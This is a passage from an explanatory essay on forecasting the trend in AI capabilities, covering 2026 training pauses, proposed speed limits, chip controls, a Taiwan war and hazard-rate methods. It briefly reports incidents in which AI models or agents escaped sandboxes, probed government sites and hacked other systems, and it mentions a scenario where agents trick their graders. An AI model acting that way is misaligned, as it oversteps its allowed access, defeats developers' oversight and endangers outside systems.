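The delay sets progress back more at first, but after about seven months the slower rate has the larger effect. Recurring delays also lower the average rate. A company that lost six weeks every year would make 10.6 months of progress in every 12, which would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about four and a half months.

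### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI paused some of its AI training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it. Axios reported that OpenAI would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The second pause followed within weeks, for the reason given in the title of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

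A trend that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.06 in eleven days. Even if both pauses had stopped all progress at OpenAI, together they would have set it back by a factor of about 1.15, far too small to see on METR's chart.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had wanted a larger step, a joint pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that he discussed the idea at a staff meeting in September, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers.

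Anthropic's delay was longer, at least six weeks. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

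The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, ran the delay through its model of AI progress and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would be 1% to 2% shorter than without the delay, whereas a full six-week stop would make it 21% shorter.

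The estimate is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run and kept doing research. During the six weeks, its staff can look for better algorithms, test them on small models and improve the models they already have. The January run will use whatever they have found, so its model should be somewhat better than a November one would have been. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls the improvements that build up during such a delay an "algorithmic overhang". Researchers go without the new model's help for six weeks, but the existing model is nearly as good an assistant.

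Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The estimate also covers only the pretraining run. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could matter more, because it slows the research itself for as long as those researchers stay in safety work.

Anyone who follows only public models may see a much larger effect. Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. If other companies did the same, a chart of public models would flatten even though unreleased models kept improving as fast as before.

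### One company can delay the trend only by the length of its lead

METR's trend follows the best model from any company. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops work for a year, the record stays flat for three months, until a rival reaches it, and then starts to rise again. The trend ends up three months late, and a longer pause by the leader would not delay it further.

The same reasoning applies to countries. If every American company stopped and Chinese companies kept their pace, the trend would be delayed by less than a year. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind.

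An American slowdown might also slow Chinese companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would. Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American ones (distillation), and they could also steal algorithms or whole models. If American models were weaker, there would be less to copy. The size of the effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and nobody has a good public estimate of that.

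Competition makes long one-sided pauses unlikely. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing everyone down together, because none exist yet.

### Amodei's proposals for a speed limit

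Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, and predicted that progress would "still seem fast". His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for an American law:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
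- Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- The government can help to control the pace of frontier development, including by blocking training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary version with a 14-day wait. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

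A 60-day wait slows progress only a little at the current pace. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 60-day-old model has a horizon about 70% as long as the newest one's, so researchers lose only a little help by using it. But if AI sped up research until the horizon doubled every two weeks, a 60-day-old model's horizon would be only about a twentieth as long as the newest one's. The wait holds progress back more as progress gets faster, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

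Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, because that comes later in the model, when progress is faster. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They used the same model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. All of these delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain.

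The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day pledge is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would delay that level by 84 days, but only if all research stopped during each wait.

### Which rules could lower the growth rate?

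A safety test can cause a single delay or a lower growth rate, depending on whether a company may train its next models during the test. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months and tests take one month. If it can train the next generation while it tests the current one, each model comes out a month late but the generations are still six months apart. If it has to finish testing before it starts the next training run, the generations are seven months apart, and a four-month doubling time becomes about 4.7 months.

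Annawang's design for a waiting period deliberately lets training continue. A company would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model, then wait 10 to 90 days before using that version for anything except safety tests. If the wait also blocked further training, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. This choice may well be right for safety, but it means the rule would do less to slow the trend.

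A limit on computing power would slow research more directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, have an auditor check the disclosures, and then shift computing away from research on capabilities. Their example is a company that devotes 64% of its computing to such research. They estimate that capping such research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

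Lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts the computing available for this research by a factor of 4.3. By the square-root formula in Cotra's calculation, the same researchers would then make discoveries about half as fast. But if the company's total computing grows 2.5-fold a year, 15% of it will match the original 64% after about 19 months. A fixed percentage cap therefore slows progress sharply at first and eventually amounts to a delay. To keep the growth rate down permanently, a government would have to keep lowering the cap or limit the company's total computing.

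elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine the two policies if politics allowed, because the cap works immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run.

| Measure | Likely effect on the trend |
|---|---|
| Disclosure, audits and liability for harm | None directly, though they may make companies more careful |
| Tests before a model goes on sale | One delay to public models |
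| Tests before the next training run may start | Lower growth rate |
| Waiting period before a model may assist AI research | Small now, larger if progress accelerates |
| Fixed cap on the share of computing used for research | Sharp slowdown at first, then a delay |
| Cap on total computing, or a share that keeps falling | Lower growth rate for as long as it lasts |

### What Washington is likely to do

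David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford evaluators, auditors and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and a slowdown that applies to every company protects the ones already ahead.

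The accusation has some merit, but other parts of the plan fit it poorly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite on both. The waiting period would also fall hardest on the companies with the best models, which include Anthropic. For a forecaster, it matters more that someone close to the president believes the accusation, because the president would have to sign the law.

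Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a law that Trump opposes would need many Republican votes.

Trump has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he announced an accord with six technology companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the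 White House is considering giving the accord legal force. Even with legal force, these controls and audits would not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

An agreement with China would make a larger difference, because America's short lead would no longer limit any slowdown. Lifland thinks reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, which only an international deal could provide. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump had turned the idea down by early October. The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't slow AI development.

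The policy writer Anton Leicht expects governments to try to control the pace of AI soon, because accidents and rapid progress will alarm people. But he also complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. Forecasters have often misjudged AI politics, as Nardo's examples illustrate, so it would be unwise to be confident either way. An American law that lowers the growth rate before the end of 2027 seems unlikely, since Congress would have to choose a mechanism, win over the president and give an agency time to enforce it. Such a law is much more plausible by 2030, especially if there is a serious accident first.

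### Europe's powers

The European Union's AI Act is an example of how slowly such laws take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would double about nine times in that period. By then the EU had also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

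According to The Next Web, the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion, enough to pay for about two weeks of computing at the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026. Losing European customers would hurt more, but a company could release its models later in Europe without changing its training schedule.

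The first test of the Act may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission has little power over the unreleased models that do most to speed up research. For now, European law is more likely to delay public releases of models in Europe than to change the worldwide trend.

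### Chip controls slow the followers

American export controls affect growth more because they limit what a developer can train. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Before then, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them.

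The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each release brings the same improvement as before, Moonshot's growth rate halves, so a doubling time of four months would become eight. If its researchers keep finding better methods between releases, each release will be a bigger improvement and the slowdown will be smaller.

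This would hardly change METR's trend, because the best models are American. It could help American companies slightly, since manufacturers can sell them any chips that China may not use. The controls matter more for how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts America's advantage in AI computing at about nine to one and argues that this matters more than a lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments.

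Parrack also considers the risk that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies each held a quarter of the American total, each would have only 2.25 times the pooled Chinese total. Export controls could also fail because of smuggling or weak enforcement. Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten them. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.

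### Gene splicing and nuclear power

In 1974, some leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, asked colleagues to voluntarily pause certain experiments. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules in February 1975. The American government issued stricter guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the dangers proved smaller than many had feared. Researchers made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982. The pause delayed the technology by months, and it then grew quickly. The pause was easier to arrange than one in AI would be, because few laboratories could do the work and companies had barely begun to compete.

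Nuclear power in the United States broke from its trend for much longer. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s, but after 1978 they ordered none for about three decades. Regulators had added safety requirements, often while plants were under construction, which raised costs and caused long delays. But regulation was only one cause. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and borrowing became expensive. Orders had already collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to even stricter rules.

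In the same period, France's state-owned utility built more than 50 reactors, mostly to a few standard designs. American rules helped to stop the growth of nuclear power in America, but not elsewhere. Inspectors can also find a reactor far more easily than a new training algorithm. The closest equivalent to a reactor in AI is a large data centre, so the proposals most likely to lower the growth rate concern computing power.

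### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for Nvidia, Google and most other designers of AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona, but in late 2025 the AI chips made there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. An invasion or a blockade could therefore stop most of the world's supply of AI chips even if no factory was damaged, partly because the factories depend on imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts.

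The best-known predictions of a war over Taiwan are not really forecasts. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Pacific, told the Senate that the threat to Taiwan could become real "in the next six years", which means by March 2027. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had told his army to be ready to invade by 2027, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to do it. Neither man gave a probability. If the chance of a war or blockade is 2% a year, the chance of one within four years is about 8%. At 5% a year, it is about 19%. Official statements about military readiness do not help much in choosing between those annual rates.

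A war over Taiwan would do damage far beyond AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that it would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of annual output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. Boston Consulting Group and the trade body estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories with new ones elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

Even so, a halt, like a funding crash, would leave companies with all the chips they already had. Sales of computing power double about every nine months, so each nine-month period brings twice as much as the one before. If the latest period brought one unit, all sales to date add up to:

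1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Half of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the last nine months. If sales stopped completely, the total would stay the same instead of doubling over the next nine months. After 18 months the world would have a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after three years a sixteenth. If factories outside Taiwan kept supplying a tenth of the previous sales volume, the total would still grow by only about 8% in the first year, compared with roughly 150% in peacetime.

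AI would keep improving in the meantime through better algorithms. If these have contributed half of past progress and keep coming at the same rate, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to eight months. After three years without new chips, the horizon would have doubled four and a half times instead of nine, leaving AI 18 months behind the old trend. If production then recovered and progress returned to its former pace, AI would remain 18 months behind.

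That estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Discoveries would probably slow too without more computing power for experiments, and a deep recession would cut research funding. On the other hand, companies could move chips from serving customers to training, perhaps on a large scale if new models promised a military advantage.

### War can also speed AI up

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project during the Second World War and tested an atomic bomb less than three years after the army took over the project in 1942. A government that thought AI would decide a war might spend as heavily on it. But if chip production in Taiwan had stopped, extra money would mostly raise the price of existing chips until new factories opened.

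The government could get more out of those chips by combining them. If four companies with equal amounts of computing power pooled all of it for one training run, the run could be four times as large as any of them could manage alone. The largest training runs have recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate they take about ten months to grow fourfold. Pooling would provide this gain only once, and the companies would have to stop most of their other work.

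China would have its own reason to spend more. It makes some AI chips without Taiwan's help, although far fewer than Nvidia sells. If American computing power stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would close a nine-to-one gap in a little over three years. American officials who expected this would have a strong motive to remove safety rules that slowed their own companies, so a war could undo a voluntary slowdown.

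A war that leaves Taiwan's factories running need not slow AI. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the longest time horizon still roughly tripled by November. According to Newsweek, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help choose targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 of them in 24 hours. Results like this give armies a reason to buy more AI, whatever investigators conclude about AI's part in the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

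Forecasters would also find it harder to follow progress during a major war. A government could classify the best models and stop outside groups such as METR from testing them. The public record might then end with the last civilian model, and forecasters couldn't tell from it whether military projects had stalled or sped up.

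## How should a trend baseline and possible breaks be combined into one forecast?

A baseline is a single line, and a list of possible breaks has no dates on it. To combine them, a forecaster has to say how likely each break is and what the trend would do afterwards. This takes six steps:

1. Choose a measure close to the thing you care about, and the past period from which to take its growth rate.
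2. Project the measure to the target date at that rate.
3. List the breaks that could change the rate before then.
4. Give each break a hazard rate.
5. State how fast the measure would grow after each break.
6. Write down in advance which observations would change the forecast.

### A worked example

Suppose we want to forecast METR's longest 50% time horizon in November 2028. If it starts at 40 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach 2,560 hours by then.

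The hazard rates in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. A technical wall gets 8% a year, regulation or an agreed slowdown strong enough to lower the growth rate gets 6%, and a war that cuts off the supply of chips gets 4%. If the breaks are independent, the rates add up to 18% a year, and the chance of no break within t years is:

P(no break) = e^(−0.18t)

This gives 70% for two years and 41% for five. (Applying the three rates once a year instead of continuously gives 69% and 39%.) Each break's share of the remaining probability is proportional to its hazard rate.

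| What happens first | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 70% | 41% |
| Technical wall | 13% | 26% |
| Regulation or agreed slowdown | 10% | 20% |
| War | 7% | 13% |

At five years, continuation is still the most likely single scenario, but its probability is below 50%. Two people who accept every number in the table can therefore seem to disagree if one says that continuation is the most likely scenario and the other says that the trend will probably not last until 2031.

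Lindy's law gives higher chances of continuation, 78% for two years and 58% for five. For a seven-year-old trend, the hazard rate under Lindy's law starts at one in seven (14%) and falls to one in twelve (8%) over the next five years, whereas in the example it stays at 18%. These figures understate the gap because Lindy's law covers both speedups and slowdowns, while the table so far includes only slowdowns.

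Long lists of threats tend to produce high totals, so it is useful to compare the total with a simple rule. Adding five threats at only 3% a year each would cut the five-year chance of continuation from 41% to 19%. The technology records that AI Impacts collected fit a total of about 8% a year. That is probably too low, but a forecaster whose list adds up to 30% or 40% should be able to explain why AI trends are so much more likely to break than trends in other technologies.

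### Adding a break upwards

AI might also speed up its own development, which forecasters have sometimes treated as a separate route to an early date. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood Research judged that most futures in which AI fully automates AI research before 2028 involve a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. The lack of unusually fast progress in 2025 therefore lowered the probability of an early date, even though it made the ordinary trend more believable.

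The next table adds an upward break with an illustrative hazard rate of 12% a year, which brings the total to 30%. It also gives an assumed doubling time after each break.

| What happens first | Doubling time afterwards | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 4 months | 55% | 22% |
| Technical wall | No further growth | 12% | 21% |
| Regulation or agreed slowdown | 8 months | 9% | 16% |
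| War | 8 months | 6% | 10% |
| Speedup from AI research | 2 months | 18% | 31% |

A speedup is now more likely than continuation at five years, but this depends on the 12% figure. At 9% or less, continuation would still be more likely.

Combining these probabilities with the assumed doubling times gives a forecast. If a wall arrives after ten months, the horizon would be about 230 hours in November 2028, while a speedup then would bring it to about 29,000 hours. Averaging over all the dates on which each break could happen gives a median of 2,560 hours and an 80% range from about 400 to 22,000. The range would be wider if it included measurement error and uncertainty about the four-month doubling time.

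The median equals the baseline, even at five years, when the trend has only a 22% chance of continuing. Slowdowns then have a 47% chance and speedups 31%, so the middle of the distribution still falls on the trend line. A baseline can therefore be a good central estimate even when the trend will probably break. If the forecast included only the downward breaks, the five-year median would fall below the baseline, but only by about nine months of progress, because many of the breaks come late and some growth continues after most of them.

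### Why hazard rates change, and affect one another

A wall is unlikely in 2027, because companies have already half-built the data centres for that year, and more likely around 2030, when spending can no longer grow as it has. If the wall's hazard rate is 2% in the first year, then 4%, 8%, 12% and 14%, the average is still 8%. Without the upward break, the five-year chance of continuation therefore stays at 41%, but the two-year chance rises from 70% to 77%. A forecaster who uses a constant rate will overestimate the risk for next year if most of the danger comes later.

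The breaks also affect one another. Rapid progress makes regulation more likely because it causes more accidents and alarms more voters, while politicians have little reason to restrain a technology that has stalled. An upward break might therefore lead to a downward one within a year or two, which makes the highest outcomes in the example less likely than calculated. War could speed up progress if governments dropped safety rules to win.

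Several items on a list can also share a cause. A blockade of Taiwan would stop chip shipments and could also set off a recession that ended investment in AI. Someone who gives "war", "chip shortage" and "funding crash" separate hazard rates, and includes the blockade in each, has counted it three times.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate raises the chance that the trend continues. If the combined hazard rate for downward breaks is equally likely to be 9% or 27% a year, the average is 18%, but the chance of five years without a downward break is 45%, compared with 41% if the rate were known to be 18%.

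### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

The baseline predicts a horizon of 320 hours in November 2027. If the doubling time had risen to eight months at the start, the horizon would be 113 hours. Suppose METR measures 100 hours that month, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. That measurement is about four times as likely if growth has slowed as if the trend has continued. A forecaster who had given such an early slowdown a 15% chance should raise it to about 40%, so the trend has still probably continued.

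Some breaks show up in other data before they affect the trend. A fall in chip sales would raise the hazard rate for a wall before any new model fell short of expectations, and a bill to cap computing for AI research would raise the hazard rate for regulation as it gained votes. Forecasters who write these signs down beforehand will find it harder to explain away a bad result or to treat every headline as a break.

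### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments and think tanks often do steps three and five of the procedure but leave out step four. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which helps British officials test their policies, sorts five scenarios by what happens to the current rate of progress.

| Rate of progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
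| Continued | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Taken off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

Scenarios with the same rate of progress differ in how society responds. In Augmented Growth, for example, people stay involved in most work and the economy booms, whereas in Transformation Economy many lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad.

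The office did not estimate how likely the scenarios are, and it expects the real future to mix elements of several, so the two of five that describe a slowdown don't imply a 40% chance of one. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, because officials are meant to use them to test such actions. A forecaster would have to account for what the government might do.

The probabilities from the worked example don't transfer directly to these categories either. If progress slows in the last few months before 2030, AI will still be able to do nearly everything the trend implied, so the result will look like "continued".

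*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also has five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. By late 2026 progress has largely stalled. In one ending, a huge training run in 2027 brings only modest gains and share prices collapse. In the other, the run succeeds and progress takes off again. The second ending shows that a break can be temporary, whereas the worked example assumes each break lasts until the target date.

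CFG finished the scenarios in April 2025. AI did not plateau in 2026, so a planner using them now should give the plateau scenario less weight or start it later.

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios by listing 25 factors and narrowing them down to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, such as an all-out race between the United States and China without automated research, then grouped the rest. It also left out a future it considered plausible but less useful for policymakers, in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale harm. That choice makes sense for planning, but it is another reason not to estimate an outcome's probability by counting the scenarios that include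 it.

The data wall, a recession, a disruption in Taiwan and a public backlash were among the 25 factors but were left out of the final nine because they act mainly through other factors. But a forecaster assigning hazard rates needs exactly these causes. Forecasters can also watch for CFG's threefold threshold. METR's central estimate for the speedup at Anthropic was about twofold.

### The AI Futures Project's explicit model

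The AI Futures Project publishes dates and probabilities, and revises them every few months. Its computer model runs many simulations with different assumptions about how fast AI improves and how much it helps researchers. The forecasters then adjust the results using their judgement. Their main milestone for most of 2026 was the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

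| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Little change | Little change |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project had moved its dates later just before the start of 2026. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 31 December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to help less before coding was fully automated.

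In April the AI Futures Project (2026) moved the dates earlier again, because METR's new tasks and the latest models implied a shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

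Because the finishing line was so uncertain, the AI Futures Project added two other methods in August. One used the revenue of AI companies. The other, which became the group's favourite, used how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them u times as fast, the simplest version assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were a speedup of 2 times in August, a doubling time of five months, and 20 times for an automated coder. The quantity u − 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

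log₂(19) × 5 months = 21 months

This gives May 2028. Starting from the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in April makes the date eight months earlier. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

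The forecasters adjusted the model's results. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the group, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland chose later dates than the model's to allow for mistakes that nobody had noticed. He thought his similar adjustment to an earlier model had turned out well.

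In November the group changed its main milestone to the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expected it in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the earlier forecasts. The group calculated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of its August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

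### How far should one surprise move a forecast?

One method in the November update kept only the simulated paths that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. The median of these paths reached a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. This method treats the speedup as a rare event in a sound model, but the model may be wrong. Suppose someone had been 90% sure of the model and thought a speedup this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the speedup, they should be only about 55% sure of the model. The paths that happen to match the speedup are then a poor guide to what comes next.

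The group knew this and also tried simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. It listed possible errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion about which had mattered.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. The step from there to AI that beats experts at nearly everything may depend on things METR did not study, such as collecting data from fields outside AI research. Someone who already doubted that step has no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. In the procedure, METR's report should raise the hazard rate for an upward break, but it provides little evidence about how far progress would go afterwards.

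In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, but also if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* made a more modest revision, raising the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The revision came after AI began to complete very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check.

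A forecast that uses the AI Futures Project's dates also has to include the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, because since August those dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. The group estimates the effects of policies such as waiting periods separately.

Suppose someone accepts a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, but assumes that a deliberate slowdown would prevent it. If a slowdown is equally likely whether or not AI is on course to reach that level, a 6% chance of one lowers the figure to 47%. But governments would have much more reason to act if AI were about to get there. If the chance of a slowdown is 30% in that case, the figure falls to 35%.

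The project's medians have moved by years within twelve months, so its dates are not precise. But others could check or dispute the reasons given for each revision, which is harder with a forecast based on general impressions.

### Who owes an explanation?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a bend in the trend. Critics answer that continuation needs an explanation too. The physicist David Deutsch argued in a TED talk that when someone predicts that a statistical trend will continue, without a good account of its cause, "you're being told a wizard did it". Trends can also contradict one another. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Another six years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the output of today's world economy. The world economy has been growing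 3% to 4% a year, so at least one of these trends has to break.

Extending a stock's price chart is not a reliable way to make money, because investors who spot a predictable rise buy at once, which tends to remove the pattern. Trading can't remove a trend in METR's time horizons, so the comparison some critics make between AI forecasts and this way of picking stocks is weak.

AI forecasters do have a causal explanation for much of the progress, which is that companies have bought more chips and hired more researchers every year. This explanation also implies that growth in spending must slow, probably around the end of the decade, so it supports extrapolation for a year or two much better than for ten. Detailed reasoning about causes doesn't always improve forecasts, as the results of the 2022 tournament showed.

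Hazard rates show how strong each side's claim is. Someone who is 90% sure that the trend will last another five years assumes a hazard rate of about 2% a year. Someone who is 90% sure that it will end within two years assumes a rate of 115% a year, or an average wait of about ten months. Lindy's law gives a starting rate of 14% a year. Both assumptions are far from that, so both people need to justify them.

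Alexander is therefore right to criticize people who confidently predict that progress will soon stall, and his critics are right to object to treating an extension of the trend to 2035 as the natural assumption. Someone who gives the trend about an 80% chance of holding through 2027, and is unsure about 2031, needs much less of an argument than either group.
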